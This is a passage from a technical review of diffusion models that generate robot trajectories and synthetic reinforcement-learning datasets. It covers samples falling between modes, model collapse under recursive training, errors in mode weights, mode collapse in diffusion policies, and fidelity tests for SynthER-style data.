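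Training separate networks for high and low noise reduced the problem, as did adding a direct connection from the noisy input to the output. The design of Karras and colleagues, which many trajectory generators use, already has such a connection. Trajectory models that predict noise without this connection and sample deterministically are more prone to the problem. Anyone counting modes in the output of these models could mistake the false peaks for real behaviours.

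### Detecting impossible samples

For most samples, the denoiser's prediction of the clean data settles well before sampling ends. Aithal and colleagues noticed that it keeps changing for samples that end up between modes, because a small movement there switches the prediction from one mode to another. They therefore calculated the variance of each sample's prediction over a range of steps and discarded the samples with the highest variance.

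| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Images of shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

In the shapes test, this would cut the share of impossible images from 5% to about 0.3%. Hands are a harder case, with missing or extra fingers as the errors, and the result rests on about 130 images labelled by eye. The best range of steps was the last 15 for the three Gaussians, but steps 850 to 700 of 1,000 for the shapes, whose layout settles early. A user with robot data would have to find the right range without knowing which samples are impossible.

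The filter might also change the distribution it is meant to preserve. If the valid samples it discards come mainly from a rare mode, that mode's weight will fall. Aithal and colleagues saw little loss of diversity on handwritten digits, but a general diversity score might not reveal such a shift.

Later work tries to prevent the bad samples instead of discarding them. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) confirms on image data that these samples are linked to a smooth score, and uses variance to decide how to adjust the score during sampling. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) aims to sharpen the score between modes using its second derivatives. Both methods assume that the region between modes should be empty. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolations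 are wanted, such as new combinations of attributes a user has asked for.

### Training on generated samples

A small share of impossible samples does more damage if the next model is trained on them. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the 25-Gaussian grid, generated 100,000 samples, trained a new model on those alone and repeated the process. By the 20th generation, the 25 modes had almost merged into one. For the images of shapes, the share of hallucinations grew roughly exponentially from its initial 5%. Filtering each generation's output by variance slowed the decline in both tests and worked much better than discarding samples at random.

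Mixing in real data also helps. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) trained each new model on a fraction α of fresh real samples and took the rest from the previous model. The true distribution was a ten-dimensional Gaussian mixture. Over 20 generations, the samples spread out steadily with α = 0.1, spread moderately but kept their structure with α = 0.5, and stayed stable with α = 0.9.

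They also derived a rule for how the errors add up. When the score errors are small, an error made m generations ago counts towards the current total with a weight of

(1 − α)^(2m)

With 10% real data (α = 0.1), an error from ten generations ago still has 12% of its original weight, compared with about a millionth at α = 0.5. If every generation adds the same error, the weights sum to 5.3 for α = 0.1, 1.3 for α = 0.5 and 1.01 for α = 0.9. The rule holds only up to constant factors and a bias term, but it suggests that going from 10% to 50% real data reduces the accumulated error far more than going from 50% to 90%. The accumulated error never falls to zero if each new model makes errors.

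*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that even with a perfect score, the distribution moves further from the truth with each generation, because samplers usually stop at a small positive noise level. In the room, suppose a sampler stops at σ = 0.05 and leaves that noise in its samples. Each generation then adds 0.0025 to the variance of a route. After 20 generations with no real data, the standard deviation has grown from 0.1 to 0.24. With 10% real data, it eventually levels off at 0.19, still above the original 0.1.

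That is nearly twice the true value of 0.1, so a little real data limits the widening without removing it.

### Getting the mode weights right

A model can put every sample in a valid place and still get the proportions of the modes wrong. When the modes are far apart, the score of the clean data barely depends on those proportions. In a comparison by Dennehy and colleagues, Langevin sampling, which uses only this score and added noise, gave two distant Gaussians the wrong proportions even after a very long run. Diffusion sampling got them right, both with the exact score and with a trained network, because it also uses the scores at intermediate noise levels, where the modes overlap.

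They measure this effect with a *diffusion score sensitivity index*. Take a mixture whose true weight is γ*, and a second mixture with the same modes but weight γ. Let ℓ(γ, γ*) be the squared difference between their scores, averaged over noise levels and noisy data. The index is

L = the smallest value of ℓ(γ, γ*) / (γ − γ*)² over all other weights γ

If the network has learned the score of some mixture of these modes, its squared weight error is therefore at most ℓ/L. For example, a score error of ℓ = 0.001 and an index of L = 0.3 allow a weight error of up to 0.058, so a route with a 30% share could get anywhere from 24% to 36% of the samples.

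The theorem covers two Gaussians of equal width and a linear noise schedule, and guarantees that L stays above a positive bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. The bound weakens if the final noise level is too low to hide the gap between the modes. It is very weak for rare modes because it includes the factor e^(−(k² + k)/4), where k grows with the imbalance. If the true weight is 1% and the model's weight could be anything from 1% to 99%, this factor is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

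Numerical calculations are more encouraging. For modes nine standard deviations apart, the index was lowest when the weights were even. The paper gives this minimum as 0.37 in the text and 0.27 in a figure caption, so the squared weight error is at most roughly three or four times the score error. The index was higher for rare modes, which means a tighter bound, but the same absolute error matters more for a mode with only 1% of the data.

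The noise schedule affects the index because it determines how much of the process happens at the informative noise levels. Dennehy and colleagues tested this with the exact score, a ten-dimensional mixture and 100 coarse steps. As they changed the schedule to lower the index, the modes' weights in the samples became less accurate and more variable, but their centres and widths stayed accurate.

They then trained models on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, with ones making up 40% of the data. With an ordinary linear schedule, the share of ones in the samples had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule that cut the index tenfold, the relative error was 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The samples looked about as good, so inspecting them individually is not enough to detect this kind of error. The test used only two digits and schedules designed to do badly, so it doesn't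 show how often ordinary schedules fail. In the room, a 31% relative error would change the right-hand route's share from 30% to 21% or 39%, and the skewness of the passing position from 0.87 to about 1.4 or 0.4.

A practitioner cannot directly calculate the index for a new dataset, because it requires the true weight and the true score. For digits, Dennehy and colleagues had to use trained models in place of the true score.

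### When the majority grows

Tests on images with known proportions show that errors in the mixture weights often favour the majority. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, used in 90% of its images. They kept the trained network fixed and changed only the settings of the stochastic sampler of Karras and colleagues. The usual colour appeared less than 90% of the time with few steps and more than 90% with many.

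In this test, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. Noise added above σ = 40 or below σ = 5 made almost no difference, which fits the finding that samples settle into a mode at intermediate noise levels. But with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, the number of steps mattered even though the sampler was deterministic. The share of its portraits of lawyers that matched the gender stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased.

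Roos and colleagues suggest that added noise moves samples from minority to majority modes more often than the other way. With an exact score and small steps, the two flows would cancel, because majority samples are each less likely to switch but there are more of them. Amplification of the majority modes therefore suggests errors in the learned score or the sampler. Lu and colleagues generate transitions with the same type of sampler, so the proportions of modes in their output may also depend on settings tuned for photographs.

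Guidance had a more predictable effect, increasing the majority's share as it became stronger. To see roughly why, suppose two digits are equally common and each has its own colour 90% of the time, so that each colour appears in half of all images. Guidance of strength w approximately multiplies a colour's share within a digit by (share within the digit / overall share)^w. At w = 1, this gives 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for the usual colour and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the other. Dividing by their sum so that the shares add up to 100%, the usual colour's share rises from 90% to almost 99%.

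The network's architecture can matter too. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained networks of different depths on photographs of celebrities, 41.68% of them men, and generated 10,000 images:

| Encoding blocks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 40.33% | 39.18% | 37.22% | 30.36% | 28.85% |

Chance variation in a sample of this size is about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain the fall. The number of weights cannot explain it either, because a two-block network with about as many weights as the six-block one generated 40.85% men. Mixtures of handwritten sixes and nines, in proportions from 60–40 to 90–10, showed the same trend.

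Hakemi and colleagues argue that deeper networks work with more abstract representations, which merge nearby training examples and let the majority dominate. They support this mainly by analogy with a classifier that takes a vote among more and more neighbours. The trend is better established than the explanation, and it may not carry over to networks for trajectories. The deeper networks also scored higher on a standard measure of image diversity, so this measure would not have revealed that the minority was shrinking.

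### Skewed data

Few controlled experiments test skewness directly. *Diffusion-based supervised learning of generative models for efficient sampling of multimodal distributions* (2025) comes closest, with a 20-dimensional mixture of four skew-normal distributions (bell curves stretched to one side) as its target. The trained generator reproduced the modes and their skewed shapes, though slightly less sharply than the original. NUTS, a widely used conventional sampler, missed one of the two peaks in the first three dimensions. However, the method starts from a formula for the density, whereas a trajectory generator has only recorded samples. The experiment therefore shows that a diffusion-based method can represent skewed modes, but not how much data it would need to learn them.

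Bhattacharya, Gorle and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *ItDPDM*, where a Gaussian diffusion model missed the second of two clear peaks in New York taxi data. They attribute this to the mismatch between continuous noise and whole-number data, and propose a model based on Poisson noise, which produces counts. Their model also came closer to the true distribution on a range of artificial count datasets. Since they were arguing for a replacement, they had little reason to tune the Gaussian model. Still, trajectory datasets also contain whole numbers, such as episode lengths and termination flags, and these are often the most skewed variables.

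One of the 150-dimensional datasets of Cherkaoui and colleagues is among the few tests that combine heavy tails with modes of unequal weight. Their two scores measure the tails of individual variables and the overall distance between distributions, but the researchers warn that neither score fully captures whether a model has learned the relevant structure. A test of skewness for trajectory models would need to report the weight, asymmetry and tail of each mode separately.

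## Whether robot policies keep several ways of acting

Diffusion policies let researchers look for lost modes in robot behaviour instead of artificial mixtures. A researcher can start a robot from the same position many times and count how often it takes each route.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the training loop of Ho and colleagues to robot control. The clean example x₀ is a short sequence of future actions, and the network also receives recent camera images or state readings. The model therefore learns the distribution of actions given an observation, whereas Diffuser generates states and actions together. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, usually eight actions, then observes again and generates a new sequence. Generating a sequence took about 0.1 seconds with 10 deterministic denoising steps.

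"Diffusion Policy: Visuomotor Policy Learning via Action Diffusion" lists the ability to represent several valid actions as one of the main advantages of generating robot actions with a diffusion model. Different starting noise can lead to different modes, and generating a whole sequence of actions helps the robot commit to one mode instead of alternating between them. The paper's example is Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When the robot could go round the block either way, the diffusion policy went left and right about equally often and kept to its choice. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either.

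Across 15 tasks, diffusion policies improved success rates by 46.9% on average. Many researchers attributed this to multimodality, although a success rate doesn't measure how many modes a policy has, and the Push-T example showed only one position and one trained policy.

### Regression with the same networks

Diffusion policies also used newer networks than the methods they beat. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by comparing generative and regression policies with the same networks on 28 benchmarks. The generative policies used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a recorded action sequence a with noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, and the network learns to predict the direction a − z. Sampling follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1, here in nine deterministic steps. The regression policies were trained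 with z and t set to zero, and predicted the actions in a single pass.

The generative policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which required high precision. One was Tool-Hang, in which a robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The gap on Push-T was not substantial.

Pan and colleagues then looked directly for multiple modes by sampling many action sequences in each of several ambiguous situations, such as when the robot is on the T-shaped block's axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster every time, and on Push-T they all went to the same side.

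They also replaced each sampled action sequence with the mean of 64 samples. In the room example, this would send about four runs in five into the block if the policy had kept both routes. The robots' success rates barely changed:

| Actions carried out | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Sample from zero starting noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
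| Mean of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In a third test, Pan and colleagues recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so each observation had only one action. Generative policies trained on these data still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the original human demonstrations. The researchers emphasise that a gap remained, but it shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variety in the human data may explain a good part of the original gap. The new demonstrations might also have been easier to imitate for other reasons, such as smoother movements.

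Their own explanation is that generative policies refine an answer over several passes, with a training target for every pass and noise added during training. To test it, they built a policy with only two passes. The first predicts an action sequence from the observation. The second receives 0.9 times that prediction and predicts the sequence again. During training, the second pass instead receives 0.9a + 0.1z, where a is the demonstrated action sequence and z is random noise. It is trained to output a, so it learns to correct imperfect inputs.

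This policy uses no noise when it controls the robot, so it always outputs the same action for the same observation and cannot represent two routes. It still matched the flow policies. On the hardest part of LIBERO, a benchmark with many different tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression. Adding noise without a second pass did no better than regression, and adding a second pass without noise did worse.

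The two-pass and flow policies had about the same error as regression on unseen demonstrations. But when small disturbances pushed the robot away from the demonstrated states, these policies' actions stayed closer than regression's to what experts did in nearby states, though Pan and colleagues do not know why.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also found that standard simulated benchmarks rarely pair one observation with several distinct actions, and that regression remained competitive on them. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a diffusion policy has kept several ways of acting.

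A policy with one mode per observation can still behave in varied ways. In Kitchen, a simulated task in which demonstrators completed chores in different orders, a regression policy and a flow policy produced about the same mix of orders over 1,000 runs each. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Observations consist of many numbers, so two demonstrators rarely act differently in exactly the same situation. The network can therefore learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one.

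### Collapse with balanced data

If sparse data were the whole explanation, policies should keep both modes when the data contain both actions for the same observation. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T. The block started rotated 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. The demonstrations were split 43% to 57% between the two directions, but every training batch paired each example with its mirror image, so the network saw both directions equally often.

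Ten diffusion policies, trained from different random initialisations, were each run 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its more common direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The more common direction varied between policies, so the task itself did not favour either direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the sampler was at fault by replacing the network with an exact denoiser computed from the demonstrations. With the same number of denoising steps, the exact denoiser produced both directions about equally often. From 256 starting noises, its samples matched 174 different expert action sequences, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained networks.

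The collapse on Push-T therefore came from a failure of learning, not from the diffusion method or its finite number of steps. But the exact denoiser reproduces recorded examples instead of generalising, so its success doesn't show how easily a network could learn to avoid the collapse.

As in the room example, an exact denoiser separates the modes because its prediction starts to follow the input as the noise falls. Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two modes and measured how far the predicted action moved. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the prediction moved by 4.29 with the exact denoiser but only 0.24 with the trained networks, 5.6% as far. In the room at σ = 2, the exact prediction rises by 3.5 as the noisy position goes from −3 to 3. If the prediction responded only 5.6% as much, it would rise by 0.2, too little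 to send samples to different sides. A small bias from training could then send nearly all of them to the same side.

They suggest that robot actions are especially prone to this because they consist of relatively few numbers and their modes lie close together. Noisy versions of the two modes then overlap over a wide range of noise levels, so the network receives similar inputs with conflicting targets.

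Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MOSS* why the separation between modes is hard to learn. They prove that an ideal deterministic sampler divides the starting noise into one region per mode, and that each region's probability equals its mode's weight. Network errors matter most near a border between regions, where a small displacement can switch the sample to another mode. Ma, Jia and colleagues expect such errors to grow when data are unbalanced, networks are small or sampling uses few steps.

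Datres and colleagues show that a sampler whose output changes slowly with its starting noise cannot give much probability to many well-separated modes. A sampler that covers such modes must either change sharply at the borders between them or generate actions in the gaps. In the room, suppose the output position changes by at most 10 for each unit of noise. The block is 2 wide, so crossing it takes up at least 0.2 units of noise. With a 70/30 split, this is about 7% of all samples, and all of them crash because of mode interpolation. A network that avoids these crashes by always staying on one side loses a mode.

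### Matching noise to actions

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only how training pairs noise with actions. Ordinary training draws independent noise for each example. Their method draws the same kind of noise for the whole batch, then uses an algorithm called Hungarian matching to pair it with the action sequences so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. If two standardised actions are −1 and +1 and the noises are 0.3 and −0.8, it pairs −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.3, for a total distance of 0.9 instead of 3.1. The method needs no mode labels and leaves the network and sampler unchanged.

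Nearby actions now tend to receive similar noise, so the noisy input carries more information about the mode. The denoiser's response on Push-T rose from 0.24 to 1.93, and the lost modes returned on all seven tasks:

| Task | Modes | Share of the ordinary policy's least-used mode, before and after | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% → 35.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% (target area covered) |
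| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3.3% → 20.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 4.4% → 33.3% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 0% → 16.0% | 100% → 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 0% → 11.1% | 86.7% → 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 2 | 0% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 2 | 0% → 50% | 100% → 90% |

Success fell noticeably on four tasks. In the two tasks with four modes, most of the loss came from the recovered mode, which the policy had not yet learned well. On Rotate QR Code, attempts in that mode succeeded only 40% of the time. The real-robot figures come from one trained policy per method and task, and the drop from 75% to 60% is a difference of three runs out of 20.

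The timing of matching also matters. Matching from the start of training on Push-T lowered the covered area to 90.3%. When Zhang and colleagues started matching at epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the data) instead of epoch 50, the preferred direction's share rose from 65% to 77%. Their rule is to begin once the policy scores at least 60% on the task, provided that every mode still appears.

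Matching restores modes more reliably than it restores their weights. In Stack Blocks, the demonstrations were split evenly between modes, but the matched policy still used one mode 80% of the time. With matching, the argument that an exact sampler reproduces the mode weights also no longer applies directly, because the noise paired with a given observation may not be Gaussian, even though the noise across the whole batch is. When the robot acts on that observation, the sampler draws from the full Gaussian, including noise that was rarely paired with it in training.

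### Policies that keep their modes

Other experiments show that collapse isn't inevitable. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 1,000 demonstrations per task, about five times as many as Zhang and colleagues used in simulation. They measured balance with an entropy score, which is 0 if every run uses the same mode and 1 if all modes are equally common. Their policies scored 0.99 on a reaching task and 0.97 on a lifting task, each with two modes. On the obstacle course with 24 successful routes, the policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 20 of them.

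However, the reaching policy succeeded in only 32% of runs and the lifting policy in only 14%. On Kitchen, balance was poor, with a score of 0.33.

Further training with reinforcement learning often removed much of the variety. On the obstacle course, four standard methods raised the success rate to at least 98% but cut the number of reliable routes from 20 to between one and about six. Longhini and colleagues suspect that shorter routes became dominant because they were easier to improve. The reward for success included no incentive to keep the others.

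Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, trained an ordinary flow-matching policy on 200 demonstrations of a navigation task with four routes. In 100 runs, the policy took the four routes 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. On a real robot that could pick up a cup by its rim or its handle, a flow policy came to favour one grasp when they cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50 or doubled the training time. They suggest that the network learned to associate each grasp with incidental details, such as small differences in the robot's starting pose. Their explanation resembles Pan and colleagues', but it fits mirrored Push-T less well, because there the same starting situation appeared with both actions.

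Training time also mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary policies concentrated on fewer modes as training went on. A policy could appear to have kept its modes at an early check, then lose them while its success rate was still rising.

Policies also fail in different ways. *VFP* (2025) reports that flow-matching policies often collapse to averaged or ambiguous behaviour, whereas the Push-T policies settled on one valid direction. Crashes would make the averaging obvious, but not the loss of other valid directions.

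### When a robot needs more than one mode

Losing a mode may do no harm while the remaining one works. The strongest practical reason to keep both is that conditions change. If someone closes the left-hand side of the room, a robot that has learned only the left-hand route is stuck, even though 30% of its demonstrations went right. If the policy kept both routes, a controller could generate ten paths and reject those that are blocked. The chance that at least one path goes right is 97% if the policy uses that route 30% of the time, but only 22% if it uses it 2.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also make this argument, but no route was blocked in their tests.

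For ordinary control, discarding unusual samples can help. In *KDPE*, Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025) generated 100 action sequences at a time and executed the one whose eighth action lay in the densest region. This raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% with a convolutional network, while choosing the sequence in the sparsest region lowered it to 71.6%. In the room, choosing the densest region would almost always select the left-hand route. That is sensible for a robot that only has to cross, but it would erase the minority route from a synthetic dataset.

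Most of a task may also offer little real choice. A robot approaching a fork needs two modes, while one already inside a narrow gate needs only one. MARS Policy uses this to save computation. Instead of pure noise, it starts each action sequence from

(1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise

where a small network chooses w separately for each action variable. To train it, Jia and colleagues find recorded moments with similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. A penalty applies if the starting points vary less than those next actions do. Other parts of the loss pull w towards 0, because recent actions are usually a better starting guess than noise. The largest w also sets the number of sampling steps, from one to ten.

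On four real-robot tasks, this raised average success by 16.67% compared with ordinary flow matching and cut the time to generate an action sequence from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. The policy kept its modes about as well as flow matching in simulation, and slightly better on three of the real tasks. Jia and colleagues' results therefore support using randomness selectively, but not removing it where the robot has several ways to act.

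Ma and colleagues use the same idea to control which mode the robot follows. They give each labelled mode its own starting distribution, and move these distributions apart near a fork and together elsewhere. Their policy followed the requested mode more than 90% of the time, even when that mode made up only 10% of the demonstrations. If the modes are labelled, a user could therefore set their weights when generating data instead of relying on the network to learn them.

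### From one observation to a dataset

None of these experiments tested a generator of whole datasets, and the collapse on Push-T may not occur in one. A model of complete trajectories learns from many starting states at once, and its modes are further apart than those of short action sequences, so the overlap that Zhang and colleagues blame for the collapse should matter less.

A single transition has few numbers, so its modes could lie closer together. But a transition generator also produces the state, and robots on the two routes are in different places for most of the way, so the same state has two distinct actions only near the fork.

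The risk is greater if the user fixes the starting state, as Diffuser does with inpainting, because the model then has to produce several continuations of one observation. It is greatest if the dataset is generated by running a diffusion policy, because if the policy always goes left from a given start, the dataset will contain only left-hand paths from there.

This fault can be hard to notice when starting states vary. A policy might always go left from 70% of them and always go right from the other 30%. The passing positions would match the original data, including their skewness of 0.87, even though the starting state completely determined the route. Detecting this requires generating many trajectories from the same starting state and comparing their routes.

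## Training agents on copies of a dataset

The most direct use of a trajectory generator is to replace a dataset with a synthetic copy and train an agent on the copy alone. The generator is trained only to match the distribution of the collected data, so if the copy lacks something that matters for the task, the agent's return should fall.

Lu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind with SynthER, their transition generator. For each D4RL dataset, they trained the diffusion model on the recorded transitions, generated 5 million synthetic ones with the 128-step stochastic sampler, and trained agents only on the synthetic data. The original datasets had between 100,000 and 2 million transitions. They chose 5 million because agents stopped improving at about that size on the one dataset where they varied the number.

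The agents were trained with three offline algorithms. Each learns a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward from a given state or action, and each guards against actions that the data don't cover in a different way. TD3+BC penalises the squared distance between the agent's action and the recorded one. IQL learns values only from recorded actions. EDAC trains many value networks and assigns lower values to actions for which their estimates differ.

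### Fidelity scores and returns

Lu and colleagues first compared SynthER with a VAE and a GAN, both designed for tables of data. They used the medium-replay dataset of halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and calculated two fidelity scores for which 1 is perfect. The *marginal score* is 1 minus the largest gap between each variable's real and synthetic cumulative distributions, averaged over all variables. The *correlation score* compares the correlations between pairs of variables in the real and synthetic data. Returns are on D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 a reference expert.

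| Training data | Marginal score | Correlation score | Return with TD3+BC | Return with IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | – | 44.8 | 43.5 |
| SynthER | 0.989 | 0.998 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| VAE | 0.942 | 0.979 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| GAN | 0.959 | 0.981 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

The diffusion model had the best scores and the best returns. Lu and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to train agents on generated experience failed largely because the generators were too weak, and these results fit that explanation. But the scores poorly predict how much return an agent will lose. The GAN's marginal score is only 0.03 below SynthER's, yet its agents got about half the return with TD3+BC and a third with IQL.

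### Parity with real data

Averaged over each group of datasets, agents trained on SynthER's samples did about as well as agents trained on real data, or better:

| Algorithm | Walking and running, real | Walking and running, synthetic | Mazes, real | Mazes, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 59.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| IQL | 62.1 | 63.7 | 40.9 | 45.6 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 92.6 | 82.6 | 102.9 |

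The large gain on the mazes with EDAC is less reliable than it looks, because over three quarters of it comes from one maze. The score there rose from 95.6 to 143.3 but varied by more than 20 points between runs.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues kept only a small random part of the data for D4RL's two-legged walker and used SynthER to expand it to 5 million transitions. With only 3% of the medium-expert dataset kept, agents trained on the expanded data scored close to those trained on the full dataset. Adding small random noise to the recorded states, a common way to enlarge a dataset, worked much less well.

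The 3% consists of about 60,000 transitions picked at random from 2 million. If runs last 1,000 steps, that leaves an average of about 30 transitions from each of 2,000 runs, so nearly every run still contributes. Sixty complete runs would contain just as many transitions but could miss a rare behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 3% of the runs would be enough.

*FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) reran SynthER with its original settings on 12 datasets, using TD3+BC and IQL, and the results mostly agree with the original ones. On the nine walking and running datasets, replacing real data with SynthER's data lowered the average score from 75.4 to 73.6 for TD3+BC and raised it from 75.1 to 76.2 for IQL. In both studies, IQL gained between 5 and 19 points on the medium and medium-replay datasets for the one-legged hopper. The original IQL gain in the mazes did not reappear.

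Campa and colleagues also built FaST, a generator without diffusion that matched SynthER. FaST uses separate models to generate a state, then an action, the next state, the reward and the termination flag. It transforms each variable into a shape that Gaussians fit well, then draws states and actions from mixtures of 15 Gaussians, much like the networks that Bishop proposed in 1994. It generated a million transitions in 19 seconds, compared with 29 minutes for SynthER. Matching the returns from real data on these benchmarks therefore doesn't require a diffusion model.

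It may not require several modes per state either. The hopper's individual state variables have several peaks and heavy tails, but when Campa and colleagues reduced the mixture for its actions from 15 Gaussians to one, the fit on unseen medium-replay data barely changed. For a given state, the data seem to contain little choice of action that a generator could fail to reproduce.

*Diffusion World Model* (2024) reports a less favourable comparison, in which agents trained with SynthER-style data did worse on every task than agents that used the paper's own method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the result. However, this version of SynthER sampled with three denoising steps instead of 128. With so few steps, each one is large and can put samples between modes even when the score is exact, so the comparison is weak evidence of how SynthER performs with its normal settings.

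### Datasets that pool two policies

The medium-expert datasets are the most relevant to mode weights, because half of each comes from an expert and half from a weaker policy. The table gives the score with real data, then with SynthER's data.

| Study and algorithm | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, TD3+BC | 90.8 → 87.2 | 101.1 → 105.4 | 110.0 → 110.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, IQL | 94.6 → 93.3 | 106.2 → 90.8 | 111.7 → 111.4 |
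| Lu and colleagues, EDAC | 104.8 → 94.1 | 105.2 → 109.7 | 114.8 → 114.7 |
| Campa and colleagues, TD3+BC | 88.6 → 77.0 | 99.1 → 94.7 | 110.4 → 110.2 |
| Campa and colleagues, IQL | 93.1 → 91.3 | 79.9 → 85.7 | 111.6 → 110.1 |

The walker's scores hardly change. The hopper's go up and down with no clear pattern, and its real-data scores are also unstable. With IQL, those real-data scores differ by 26 points between the two studies, more than any change due to synthetic data. In the original study, the hopper's IQL scores on synthetic data also varied by 17.9 points between runs.

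Halfcheetah is different, because its score fell in all five comparisons. The two largest falls, of 10.7 and 11.6 points, are too big to dismiss as noise. In the original study, the results also became less consistent, with the standard deviation between EDAC runs rising from 0.7 to 10.1.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that a shortage of expert behaviour in the generated data was not the cause. When they gave TD3+BC larger networks, agents trained on synthetic halfcheetah data scored 100.1, compared with 95.5 for agents trained on real data. The samples must have contained enough expert behaviour for a larger agent to learn from.

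Diffusion may not be the cause either, since FaST's data also lowered the TD3+BC score, from 88.6 to 82.0. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is how TD3+BC uses its data. Its penalty is a squared error, so if the two policies choose different actions in the same state, it pulls the agent towards their average. Recorded states may differ just enough for the agent to distinguish the policies, and slightly blurred synthetic states would make this harder.

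The generator's size may also help explain how large the fall was in the replication. The original experiments used a denoiser about four times larger than usual for this dataset. In the replication, sampling took almost the same time for every robot, which suggests that the denoiser was the default size for all of them.

Returns alone cannot distinguish changed mode weights from interpolation between modes. A direct check would be to label each synthetic transition as medium or expert, using a classifier trained on the separate medium and expert datasets that D4RL also provides. If the classifier labeled 35% of the transitions as expert instead of 50%, the generator would have changed the mode weights. If the share was right but many transitions were hard to classify, mode interpolation would be the more likely problem.

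### What the fidelity scores miss

A generator can have perfect marginal and correlation scores and still produce impossible transitions. Take three variables from the room robot, each equal to +1 or −1:

| Side of the centre line | Sideways action | Distance from the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| right (+1) | right (+1) | grows (+1) |
| right (+1) | left (−1) | shrinks (−1) |
| left (−1) | right (+1) | shrinks (−1) |
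| left (−1) | left (−1) | grows (+1) |

If the four rows are equally common, each variable is +1 half the time and the correlation between any two is zero. The product of all three is always +1, so any two determine the third.

Suppose a generator chooses each variable by an independent coin toss. It matches every marginal distribution and every pairwise correlation exactly, so both scores are 1. But it produces all eight combinations of signs equally often, including four that never occur in the data. Half of its samples are therefore physically impossible, such as those in which the robot stands on the right, steers right and ends up closer to the centre.

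The marginal score can also hide a missing mode, because it averages over all the variables in a transition, and a halfcheetah transition has 41. If a generator dropped a mode containing 30% of the data, and the modes differed in only one variable, that variable's gap would be 0.3. If the other 40 variables matched perfectly, the score would still be 0.993, higher than SynthER's. Tails affect the score even less. Cutting off the top 0.1% of a variable's values changes that variable's gap by only 0.001, although it can remove most of the skewness.

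### Better tests

The *joint shape* of the data can be tested by training a classifier to tell real samples from synthetic ones and measuring its accuracy on samples it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

If the best possible classifier is only 50% accurate, the two distributions are the same. In the coin-toss example, the best classifier calls a sample synthetic when the product is −1 and real otherwise, and it is right 75% of the time. If a generator sent every robot left when 30% should go right, the best classifier would be right 65% of the time. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best one, so a result near 50% is weak evidence that the distributions match unless the classifier is good.

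Measuring *mode coverage* means counting the samples in each known mode and calculating each mode's centre, width and skewness. This is the most direct test of what a generator has preserved, but it requires defining the modes first.

*Dynamics error* measures whether each transition could really happen. The researcher puts a simulator into the generated state s, applies the generated action a, and compares the result with the generated next state s′ and reward r:

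error = ‖s′ − simulated next state‖² + (r − simulated reward)²

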